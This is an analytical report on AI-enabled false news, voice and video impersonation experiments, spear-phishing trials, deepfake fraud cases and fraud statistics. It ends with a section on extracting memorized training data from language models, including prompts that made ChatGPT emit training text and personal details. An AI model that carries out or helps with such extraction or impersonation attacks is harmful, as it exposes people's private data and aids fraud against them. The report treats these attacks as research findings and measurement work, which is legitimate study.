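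Quotations from invented people are easier to check, because an organization knows who works for it. Writing on Techdirt in June 2026, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, named five supposed EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted in the previous two months. None of them exists. The quotations are therefore certainly false, though the evidence that a model wrote them is circumstantial. Richman thinks publishers use AI because it costs less than journalists. If so, some false news is published to save money, without any propagandist involved.

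### What gets counted

Counts of court cases rise both when people use language models more and when judges pay more attention to invented cases. Suppose 10,000 filings in one year contain invented cases, and 5% of them end up in a database, giving a count of 500. The next year only 8,000 filings contain them, but judges have become suspicious and 10% end up in the database. The count rises to 800 although the number of such filings has fallen by a fifth. Conversely, Charlotin's falling figures could mean that judges have tired of writing about the subject.

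Threat reports depend even more on what their publisher can see. OpenAI can see how people use its own models, but operators can use other models instead. In October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local computers. OpenAI might never have learned of the campaign if the user hadn't asked ChatGPT for help.

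A provider also chooses what to publish. The June 2026 report describes posts that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and others that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been breached. OpenAI needs data centres, and it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. The report acknowledges that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns and that the posts had no meaningful effect. Readers can't tell how many other campaigns OpenAI found that month and left out.

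### Elections

The threat reports contain little sign that cheap generated text flooded voters with persuasive lies, a common fear before the 2024 elections. None of the five operations from May 2024 spread far, and the two Chinese campaigns aimed at American debates in 2026, a midterm year, got the lowest rating. One Fish Food user drafted a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, and the most ambitious of the user's projects had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity on the ground matching these plans.

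The evidence on the US midterms is thin. OpenAI published reports in February, June, August and October 2026, so they miss the last weeks before the vote on 3 November. They count posts and views but don't measure whether votes changed. Anthropic found that few US conversations with Claude in late September concerned elections. This is reassuring about conversations with Claude as a route to voters, but it doesn't cover generated posts on social media.

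Dark Clark, the most successful operation OpenAI has reported, put its effort into a believable institution, paid staff and a few well-timed fakes. The main fear in 2024 was the volume of false text, but watching for large numbers of similar posts would be a poor way to find another operation like it.

### Does more false text mean more belief?

There is a good case that false text in circulation has an effect. Experiments show that people who read a model's arguments often change their minds, so more arguments in circulation should persuade more people. Invented references have multiplied as researchers have started using AI, and most get past the people who are supposed to check them. Even an article that no human reads may matter if an assistant with web search repeats it.

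The argument that language models change little rests on readers' limited attention. A post with 57 views can't convince more than 57 people, however persuasive it is. The campaign against Takaichi produced YouTube videos with at most four views each, and the most-viewed of its memes that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. Propagandists also had plenty of false text before language models, since they could copy it, translate it or pay someone to write it. If readers' attention was always the limit, making text easier to produce changes little. The tiny effect of eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot also supports this view.

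The attention argument is stronger for social media, where most generated posts go unread, than for court filings, reference lists and news sites, where readers assume that someone has already checked the text. One careless professional can let a false statement through in these settings, and if a tool produces more false statements, more will be accepted.

Nobody measured how many people believed the false claims, even in the most successful campaign. Bolivia's denial shows that officials took the rumour about the water supply seriously, but they may have been responding to a handful of worried callers, and the denial may have spread the rumour further. A quick survey asking La Paz residents whether they had heard the clip and whether they were storing water would have been better evidence than the rating of 5.

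## Experiments on impersonation: who can tell a copy from a person

An experiment on voice clones can measure whether listeners recognise the voice, whether they notice that a computer generated it, or whether they refuse a request for money. Most experiments measure only one of these outcomes, but each can happen without the others. A man who hears his daughter's voice on the phone asking for money might believe it is her and still refuse, or find the voice slightly odd and pay anyway because he is frightened. If listeners miss 40% of voice clones, it doesn't follow that 40% of listeners would send money.

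A language model can find details about a target, write in the style of a colleague or friend, and keep a conversation going in real time. Voice and image generators can copy a particular person's voice and face. None of this requires much skill or money. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) report that their tool searched the web for each participant and wrote a profile that was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The commercial service that made the voice clones in the best-known listening experiment costs as little as $5 a month.

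### Recognising a voice and noticing a clone

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested recognition and detection separately. They used recordings of 220 speakers and cloned each voice from two short samples. They asked 304 listeners to judge whether two clips with different words came from the same person. These listeners didn't know that some clips were generated.

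When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so the listeners weren't answering "same" to everything.

Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. Half the clips were generated. Listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A clone can therefore sound like the right person and still have flaws that some listeners notice when they look for them. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge. The clips averaged about five seconds, so a long phone call might give a listener more evidence.

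These listeners compared the voices of strangers. A father knows his daughter's voice far better, which should help him notice a poor clone, but he also has no reason to doubt that it is her. We can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated an online listening game from 2021 with newer voices. The 1,768 players judged real recordings and fakes from 138 systems, and found out after each clip whether they were right. They identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in 2021, but recognised only 64.1% of the real voices as real, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in generated speech but have become suspicious of real speech.

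The second half of this conclusion is more convincing than the first. Players caught about the same share of fakes as before but mistook many more real recordings for fakes, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well. Better generators are the obvious reason, since players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services. Some of the real recordings also came from collections that didn't exist in 2021, and these may have been harder to judge.

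Listeners are more suspicious in some experiments than in others. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that its listeners leaned towards calling clones human. A game about spotting fakes probably makes people more suspicious than a neutral listening task does.

Practice helps a little at best. In the listening game, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% after the fifteenth, though some of the weaker players may have stopped by then. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to generated speech but not the accuracy of their answers. People in a study by Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, did better than chance on both faces and voices, but as the title indicates, skill with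 one doesn't seem to carry over to the other.

### Passing as a person in conversation

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with 126 students and 158 online workers, and later 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 online workers. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation.

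| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, playing a character | not tested | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, playing a character | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

A score of 50% means that interrogators couldn't tell the system from a person. GPT-4.5 scored higher, so interrogators usually picked it as the human over the actual person. Its success depended on instructions to play a particular kind of young person. People who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no better at identifying it.

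The interrogators knew that one of the two was a machine, so they had more reason to be suspicious than a fraud victim does. But they had nothing to lose by being wrong, and in 61% of the games they made small talk, which models imitate well. Those who typed something bizarre were right more often, although they may just have been better interrogators.

Passing as a person is also easier than passing as a particular person, whose friends know their job and history. Shared knowledge may have helped in the student games, where players could ask about campus life and did better than the online workers. But the students still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human 69% of the time.

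Spoken conversation was still harder to fake at the start of 2026. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that human judges correctly classified 73% of spoken dialogues overall, and 84% of those between a person and a machine. Nine AI models did much worse as judges, averaging 45%. Newer speech systems may well be more convincing.

### Faces on video and identity checks

PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a study in which viewers who got no warning rarely noticed anything unusual about a deepfake video. Among viewers who did get a warning, 78.4% still failed to identify the deepfake, and they mistook a genuine video for the fake more often than they chose correctly.

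Many video experiments use recorded clips. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), for example, had 110 people judge 20 real and 20 fake clips. A live video call is harder for an impersonator because the fake face has to stay convincing whatever happens during the call. Remote identity checks exploit this by asking applicants to turn their head, smile or cover part of their face.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil et al., 2026) tested such a check against two publicly available face-swapping tools. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with somebody else's face. Detection software scored each session for signs of manipulation. While the volunteers sat still, a randomly chosen face-swapped session had an 88% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. When the software averaged its scores over the gestures, that chance rose to 99%.

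The complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Turning away one honest customer in nine would be a serious problem for a bank. The true rejection rate could be higher, because the researchers left out sessions in which someone ran out of time and didn't record how many there were. There were only six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group, so the error rates might not hold for the public.

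One type of gesture made one of the tools harder to detect than sitting still did, so a check that worked against last year's software may need replacing. Each gesture typically took 3.6 or 4.0 seconds in attacks and 3.1 in genuine sessions, but the times overlapped too much to separate the two reliably. Firc and colleagues cite earlier research in which live face swaps got past commercial checks, including some whose vendors advertised an active test.

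This kind of check tests only whether the face is live, not whether an identity document is genuine. Voice authentication has a similar gap, because it compares a caller with a stored recording. Barrington and colleagues' listeners did a similar task and usually accepted the clones, although software may use different cues. A bank needs a second test to find out whether the voice is generated. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was 94.5% accurate overall, but only 84% accurate on fakes from generators built like language models.

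### Phishing emails

Phishing means impersonating a trusted sender in a message to get people to click a link or give away information. Spear phishing is the personalised version. In two trials, researchers sent real emails and counted clicks.

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, by offering a $5 gift card or donation. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and learned only afterwards that the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. A week before the first emails, the employees were briefed to expect phishing and delete anything suspicious.

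| Email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | about 4% |
| Written by a human expert | 54% | 24% |
| Personalised by a model | 54% | 10% |
| Personalised by a model, with human help | 56% | not tested |

The university trial is the better guide to what happens at work. Heiding and colleagues' participants were expecting emails from a study, which probably made them more willing to click, whereas the university's employees had just had a warning. Heiding and colleagues' trial also had only about 25 people per group, so its click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 75%. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model equalled the experts.

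The experts' emails also differed between the trials. In the smaller trial, everyone in the expert group got the same message about a research project. At the university, a security researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets, and those emails got more than twice as many clicks as the model's. Czybik and colleagues used open models that run on local computers, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

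Personalisation by a model reportedly almost tripled the click rate, but this compares different kinds of employee. The personalised emails went only to people with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. About 600 employees with public information also got generic emails, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and how much information there was. Their average was about 6%, so personalisation seems to have nearly doubled the click rate.

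More information about a target didn't necessarily make the emails more effective. Employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, compared with over 12% for the others. People with a large public presence may be warier of strangers' invitations, or the models may have made poor use of the extra material.

Criminals care about time and money as well as the click rate. The researcher needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails and got 24 clicks. The models personalised emails for about three cents each and got 330 clicks from 3,310 people. However, the university had set its spam filter to let all these emails through, and someone who clicks a link can still refuse to type in a password.

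Model-written emails can also work without personalisation. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) found that emails posing as internal university messages worked about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them.

Some researchers ask people what they would do instead of deceiving them. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people said which text messages they would be willing to click on. They chose 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of those by human authors, a difference that could be due to chance. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured suspicion instead of clicks because attacking real targets raises ethical concerns. These ratings can help explain why a message is believable, but as *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) points out, they don't measure behaviour in the field.

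### A week of friendly messages

Romance scammers spend weeks winning someone's trust before they suggest an investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated the trust-building stage without the romance or the theft. For seven days, participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours' training, and the other a language model. An ethics board approved the deception, staff monitored the chats for signs of distress, and participants learned the truth at the end. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

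These 22 participants reported more trust in the model than in the human partner, and most sent it 70–80% of their messages. One described the model's companionship as "almost addictive". Some briefly suspected that it wasn't human, usually because its messages showed so much knowledge.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) agreed to the model's request and four (18%) agreed to the human partner's. This is weaker evidence than the trust scores because the two partners recommended different apps. The difference of six people could also be due to chance, unless all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the model's. The human partners were also beginners, without the months of experience a professional scammer has.

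Installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. Former scam-centre workers told the researchers that their bosses left the final request for money to senior human staff, although workers routinely used ChatGPT to translate and draft messages.

### Warned participants and surprised victims

Participants in a detection experiment know to look for fakes. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of voices in scam calls, told people in advance that some voices were AI-generated. Half the clips in Barrington and colleagues' detection test were fake, whereas almost none of the calls most people get from relatives are fake.

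Suppose one in 1,000 calls from a familiar voice is a clone, and a listener judges every call as accurately as the people in that test did. Out of 10,000 calls, she would catch six of the ten clones but also suspect more than 3,200 genuine calls. People can't keep suspecting their family this often, so a real victim is probably much less alert than a participant in an experiment.

Warnings can nevertheless change what people do. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), 240 paid volunteers played the secretary of an invented company. They had opted in to studies that involve deception, but didn't know that the callers were machines. Each got three calls in random order. Two were harmless, and in the other the caller posed as a colleague or business contact and asked for a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number, all fictitious.

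When the instructions said only to be professional, 46 of 60 volunteers gave the caller the requested information. Two further groups got progressively clearer warnings. In the last group, which was told that the company had already suffered such attacks, 20 of 60 gave up the information. The groups took part one after another instead of being randomly assigned, but the drop is too large to dismiss. The absolute rates are less reliable, since people may guard a made-up password less carefully than their own.

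The calls used ready-made voices, not clones of anyone the volunteers knew. A plausible job title and a reason for calling were enough to persuade just over half of the volunteers to give the information. Of the 116 who didn't, 48 said they weren't authorised, or suggested a colleague or an email to the company's general address, without refusing outright or accusing the caller. These replies protected the information even if the volunteers believed the caller.

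## Fraud reports and documented impersonation cases

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. A complaint counts as "AI related" if it contains any reference to AI, so the figures depend on what complainants wrote, which may differ from what the fraudsters used.

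### What official figures record

Fraud reports can be wrongly left out of the AI-related category or wrongly included in it. Victims who pay a scammer without realising the voice was cloned won't mention AI. Those who lose savings to a fake fund that promised profits from an AI trading program probably will, even if the fraudsters used no AI. This second error could be large, because investment scams make up 71% of the AI-related losses.

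| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Romance and family emergencies | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| Identity theft | $186m | $1.6m | 0.9% |

In business email compromise, fraudsters typically pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money to the wrong account. The FBI gives the $19 million figure for romance and family emergencies separately from the more than $5 million that victims said they lost to "distress" scams, in which a caller may clone a relative's voice. It treats these as part of the same type of fraud but doesn't make clear how the two sums overlap.

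Complaints that mention AI therefore account for only 1–2% of the losses from most kinds of impersonation. These shares may understate even the reported use of AI, because the FBI's breakdown by type omits about 40% of the AI-related complaints and $95 million of the losses. If all $95 million came from business email compromise, the AI-related share of losses in that category would be about 4%.

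People aged 60 and over reported 39% of the AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so there is little sign that AI-related fraud affects them more heavily than other fraud does. According to its comparison tables for this age group, the FBI didn't record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure from which to calculate a trend.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, records who the fraudster claimed to be, but its main published breakdowns don't separate out cases involving AI. It received more than a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses up nearly 20% to $3.5 billion (FTC, 2026). According to *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026), most of the reports involved no loss, and fraudsters posing as businesses, often banks, took $1 billion.

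Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls. Losses to these impostors rose by only about 6%, from $866 million to $920 million, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026). Scammers who send many low-cost messages can raise the number of reports much faster than the amount they steal. The FTC's and FBI's totals shouldn't be added together, because the FTC database also includes reports from other law enforcement agencies.

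Britain's figures also have no separate category for AI. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted £450.7 million in losses in 2024 from frauds in which victims authorised the payment themselves. It divides these frauds into eight types, including impersonation of bank staff or police and "CEO fraud".

### Why the AI share is uncertain

Reported fraud losses are "just a fraction of actual losses", according to an FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Victims may not report a loss because they are ashamed or see no chance of getting the money back. Those who do report may still be at risk. The FBI warns that scammers pose as staff of its own complaint centre, and use AI-generated videos, to target people who have already lost money.

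Underreporting makes the total too low, but it doesn't change the AI share if victims of AI-assisted fraud are as likely to report as other victims. The reported share also depends on whether those who report know how the fraud worked. Suppose AI played a part in 40% of losses and one in ten of those victims realised it. The official share would be 4%, the same as if AI played a part in 5% of losses and four in five of those victims realised it, so we can't use the FBI's figure to tell which case is closer to the truth.

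Victims often have no way to know whether a scammer used AI. The former scam-centre workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT routinely, but the people they wrote to saw only ordinary messages. Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice may later learn that the real person never rang, but without a recording there is little to distinguish a clone from a good mimic on a bad line.

AI-related investment losses were $632 million, out of over $8 billion in all investment losses. The FBI argues that this gap shows many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many probably don't, but the gap would be the same if most of those scams used no AI.

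### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's UK-based chief financial officer. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

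Hong Kong police told reporters that everyone on the call except the employee was fake. The fraudsters imitated real people using video and audio of them found on YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The South China Morning Post reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). He learned of the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen.

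The employee checked the suspicious message in a meeting that the fraudsters had arranged. Seeing and hearing several colleagues would normally be good evidence, but here the fraudsters controlled everything he saw and heard. The enquiry to headquarters exposed the fraud because it used a different channel, but by then the money had gone. In Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*, Arup says that nobody had compromised its internal systems, so better computer security might not have helped.

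### The imitation of Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025 someone posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them got voicemails, and one got a text inviting them to talk on Signal. *The Washington Post* revealed the attempt in July, citing a State Department cable that said the impostor had used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style. The department thought the aim was probably to get information or access to accounts.

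Signal lets users choose their own display name, so the official-looking address did not show who the sender was. Voicemail suits a cloned voice because the target can't interrupt with a question. US officials said the attempts had failed, and no loss is publicly known. The case is good evidence that an impostor could reach senior politicians directly, but not that the imitation would have fooled them in a conversation.

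The FBI issued a notice in May 2025 about messages impersonating senior US officials. In December it issued another, stating in the title that the campaign was continuing.

### Remote workers from North Korea

North Korean IT workers take remote jobs under false identities, and much of their pay goes to the government. KnowBe4, a US company that trains staff to recognise phishing, hired one as a software engineer in 2024 and later published an account. The applicant used an American's stolen identity, so he passed the background check. His photo was a stock picture altered with AI. Interviewers spoke to him in four video calls and thought he matched the photo.

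KnowBe4 then sent his work laptop to an address that the company describes as a "laptop farm", where an accomplice keeps employers' computers running so that workers abroad can connect to them and appear to be in the United States. Malware began loading on the laptop almost at once. The security team noticed and isolated it the same evening, and KnowBe4 reported no loss of data.

During hiring, the background check showed that the American existed and had a clean record, and the interviews showed that the man on screen looked like the photo, but nobody established that the man on screen was that American.

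Other employers have lost more. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for running a laptop farm that helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and brought in over $17 million, mostly in wages. Since many such workers do the job they were hired for, that figure overstates the employers' financial losses. It also does not account for the information the workers could see on company networks.

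FBI statistics are a poor guide to this scheme. They include almost $13 million in AI-related employment losses, but the FBI defines employment fraud as cases where somebody wrongly believes they have a legitimate job and loses money or launders it. An employer deceived by an applicant doesn't fit that definition well. The FBI does describe interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the voice, and says direct losses seem small because these applicants usually want access to private networks.

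### The fake lawyers of 2026

The best-documented recent case is an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in November 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces charges against three men arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom, whose extradition was still pending. The title refers to "Super Intelligence", but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that the indictment refers only to artificial intelligence. The allegations have not been proved in court.

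They allege that the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half and stole about $129 million. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the usual sequence:

1. An employee, often in accounting, got an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal.
2. In a phone or video call, the fraudsters used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face.
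3. The supposed chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm.
4. A member of the group, posing as that lawyer, told the employee where to send the money.

The group generally used the names of real lawyers, so an employee who looked one up would have found a real person at a real firm. One defendant allegedly had a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call". Brinsa quotes a passage from it that covers what to say if the employee asks who else has signed a confidentiality agreement. The scripted answer was that nobody had yet, which gave the employee a reason not to consult a colleague.

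Two of the alleged attempts had different outcomes, although each deceived an employee. At a New York investment bank, the employee authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but someone in the back office who had not been on the call stopped it. The indictment doesn't explain why. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million.

Fraudsters used a similar method on Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using a clone of a senior lawyer's voice then confirmed the request. The chairman had his finance department send €95 million abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong.

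Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and the authorities, who recovered about €53 million. Some €36 million is still missing after passing through several accounts and into cryptocurrency. These details come from two unnamed sources, and Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, so the Italian account is less reliable than one based on court documents. The recovered and missing amounts also leave about €6 million unaccounted for.

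The $129 million that a single group allegedly stole is more than four times the FBI's total for AI-related business email compromise in 2025. The comparison is rough because the indictment covers a longer period and victims in several countries. Still, if the allegations are right, the gap suggests that many companies either don't report such losses to the FBI or don't mention AI when they do.

### Building an invented borrower

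The fraudsters in these cases relied on the reputations of real people. Synthetic identity fraud is slower because an invented borrower starts with no reputation. The Federal Reserve described the usual process in 2019. A fraudster combines a real Social Security number, often a child's, with an invented name and date of birth, and applies for credit. The lender refuses because the applicant has no credit history, but the application can prompt a credit bureau to open a file on the invented person.

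The fraudster then opens a small account or gets somebody with good credit to add the invented person as an authorised user of a card. The card's good record can appear in the invented person's credit file. After months or years of punctual payments, lenders raise the credit limits. The fraudster then borrows as much as possible and disappears.

Most of this fraud depends more on patience than on AI. Generated material is more useful when a bank asks applicants to prove their identity. In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated pictures for driving licences and passports, and had combined them with stolen or invented personal details to open accounts. Some of these accounts received the proceeds of other frauds.

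FinCEN's warning signs include a photo that appears in an online gallery of generated faces, and an applicant who uses third-party webcam software or reports repeated technical faults during a live check. FinCEN asked banks to include a standard keyword when they report such cases. Counting the reports with this keyword could eventually give a better figure than consumer complaints, because bank staff can examine the documents, but it would miss every fake that the banks accepted.

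Since 2020, the Social Security Administration has let participating financial firms check, with the customer's consent, whether a name, birth date and Social Security number match its records. This check should catch an invented name attached to a child's number, even if the fake licence looks convincing.

Reports from AI providers contain clearer evidence of people using models to get jobs for fictitious applicants than to get loans for them. In February 2025 OpenAI described banned accounts whose activity resembled the North Korean scheme. The users generated CVs, cover letters and online profiles for fictitious applicants, and created other personas to supply references. They also asked for answers to technical interview questions and excuses to avoid video calls.

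Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers kept using Claude after they were hired. Some seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without it. Such use lets an unqualified person keep a job as well as seem believable when applying, so good work is no longer much evidence that the employee is who they claim to be. Neither company's report gives a rate for such use.

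### Growth rates from firms that sell checks

Companies that sell identity checks publish far more dramatic figures. Sumsub, for example, announced in 2023 that deepfakes had risen from 0.2% of the fraud it detected in the United States in 2022 to 2.6% in the first quarter of 2023, and from 0.1% to 4.6% in Canada. These are increases of 1,200% and 4,500%, but other kinds of fraud still made up more than 95% of what Sumsub found in each country.

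The growth rate is also imprecise because the starting figures are small. A share reported as 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15% before rounding, so Canada's increase could have been anywhere from about 3,000% to about 9,000%.

A change in customers or software can produce much of such a rise. Suppose a firm's customers face 20 deepfake attempts in one year, and its software catches five. The next year they face another 20, but better software catches 15, and the firm catches 40 more at a cryptocurrency exchange it has newly signed up. It can truthfully announce that detected deepfakes rose 1,000%, from five to 55, although its original customers faced no more attempts than before.

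Vendors have data that the authorities lack, because a bank has little reason to tell the police about every fake passport its software rejects. The vendors' figures may be a reasonable early sign that criminals are trying something new. But a blocked attempt costs the bank almost nothing, so growth in attempts is weak evidence of growth in losses.

Official totals put a rough limit on how fast losses to AI-enabled impostors can have grown. Impostor losses reported to the FTC rose by nearly 20% in 2025. If losses to AI-enabled impostors had grown tenfold that year while all other impostor losses stayed the same, the AI-enabled share would have risen from about 2% of the total to about 18%. Faster growth would require a smaller starting share, unless AI replaced older methods or people became less likely to report losses.

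Surveys of companies are also hard to reconcile with official figures. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that three-quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year, and that a quarter of victims had lost over $1 million. The FBI recorded only 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with total losses of $30 million, equivalent to about 30 losses of $1 million each.

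Part of the difference comes from definitions, since a "suspected incident" can be one odd phone call that somebody ignored. The FBI's breakdown is also incomplete. The million-dollar losses are harder to explain by these reasons. Either companies seldom report them to the FBI as AI-related, or the survey's respondents had suffered far more than most businesses.

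## Extraction tests: how much training data can be recovered

Researchers test how much memorized text can be recovered from a model by prompting it and comparing its output with text that was, or probably was, in its training data. The results range from under 1% of ordinary Wikipedia passages to almost all of a *Harry Potter* novel, so they depend heavily on which text a test uses and what counts as success.

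### How to measure extraction

The standard test uses 100-token passages from the training data. A token is a word or part of a word, and 50 tokens are about 38 words. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and count the passage as extracted if the model produces the next 50 exactly. They usually make the model choose the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always produces the same output.

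*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test can miss a memorized passage. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B continued a passage correctly for 36 tokens. The correct next token was only the second most likely, so the model produced a different one and the rest of the continuation was wrong. The standard test counts this as a failure. But with some randomness in the choice of tokens, as in most public assistants, the model would produce all 50 tokens correctly 16.2% of the time, so someone who tried about six times could expect to see the passage.

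Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability q that a single attempt returns the exact continuation. The chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of returning the passage, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of returning it at least once, and about 2,300 attempts have a 90% chance. The attacker still has to work out which answer is right, but Hayes and colleagues point out that people can check a phone or credit card number by other means.

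A probability of 0.001 is very high for 50 exact tokens, because it is the product of 50 separate probabilities. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.9, the product would be only about 0.005.

Exact matching also misses continuations that differ by a comma or a word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts near matches. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when near matches were included.

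### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In the best-known early test, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2. They looked for samples to which the model assigned suspiciously high probability, for example compared with another model. They selected 1,800 samples and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that over 600 were word-for-word training text. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Because the researchers selected the most suspicious samples, the one-third success rate doesn't measure how much of GPT-2's output is memorized.

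Some of the extracted strings came from a single training document, so a model can memorize a string that isn't widespread on the web. But GPT-2 was still trained on these strings repeatedly, because it went through its training data about 12 times and a string could also appear several times in the same document.

Later work found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt includes more of the preceding text. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes repetition as one of the strongest factors.

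The standard test works badly on chatbots, which tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues describe prompts that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training text. They report recovering over 10,000 different passages from GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $200, the longest of them over 4,000 characters. They couldn't choose which passages they got, so the method would have been little help in finding a particular person's details.

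Developers have since trained assistants to refuse such requests and added filters that block copied text. Researchers now measure how much of a particular document they can recover, instead of counting passages.

### Books in open models

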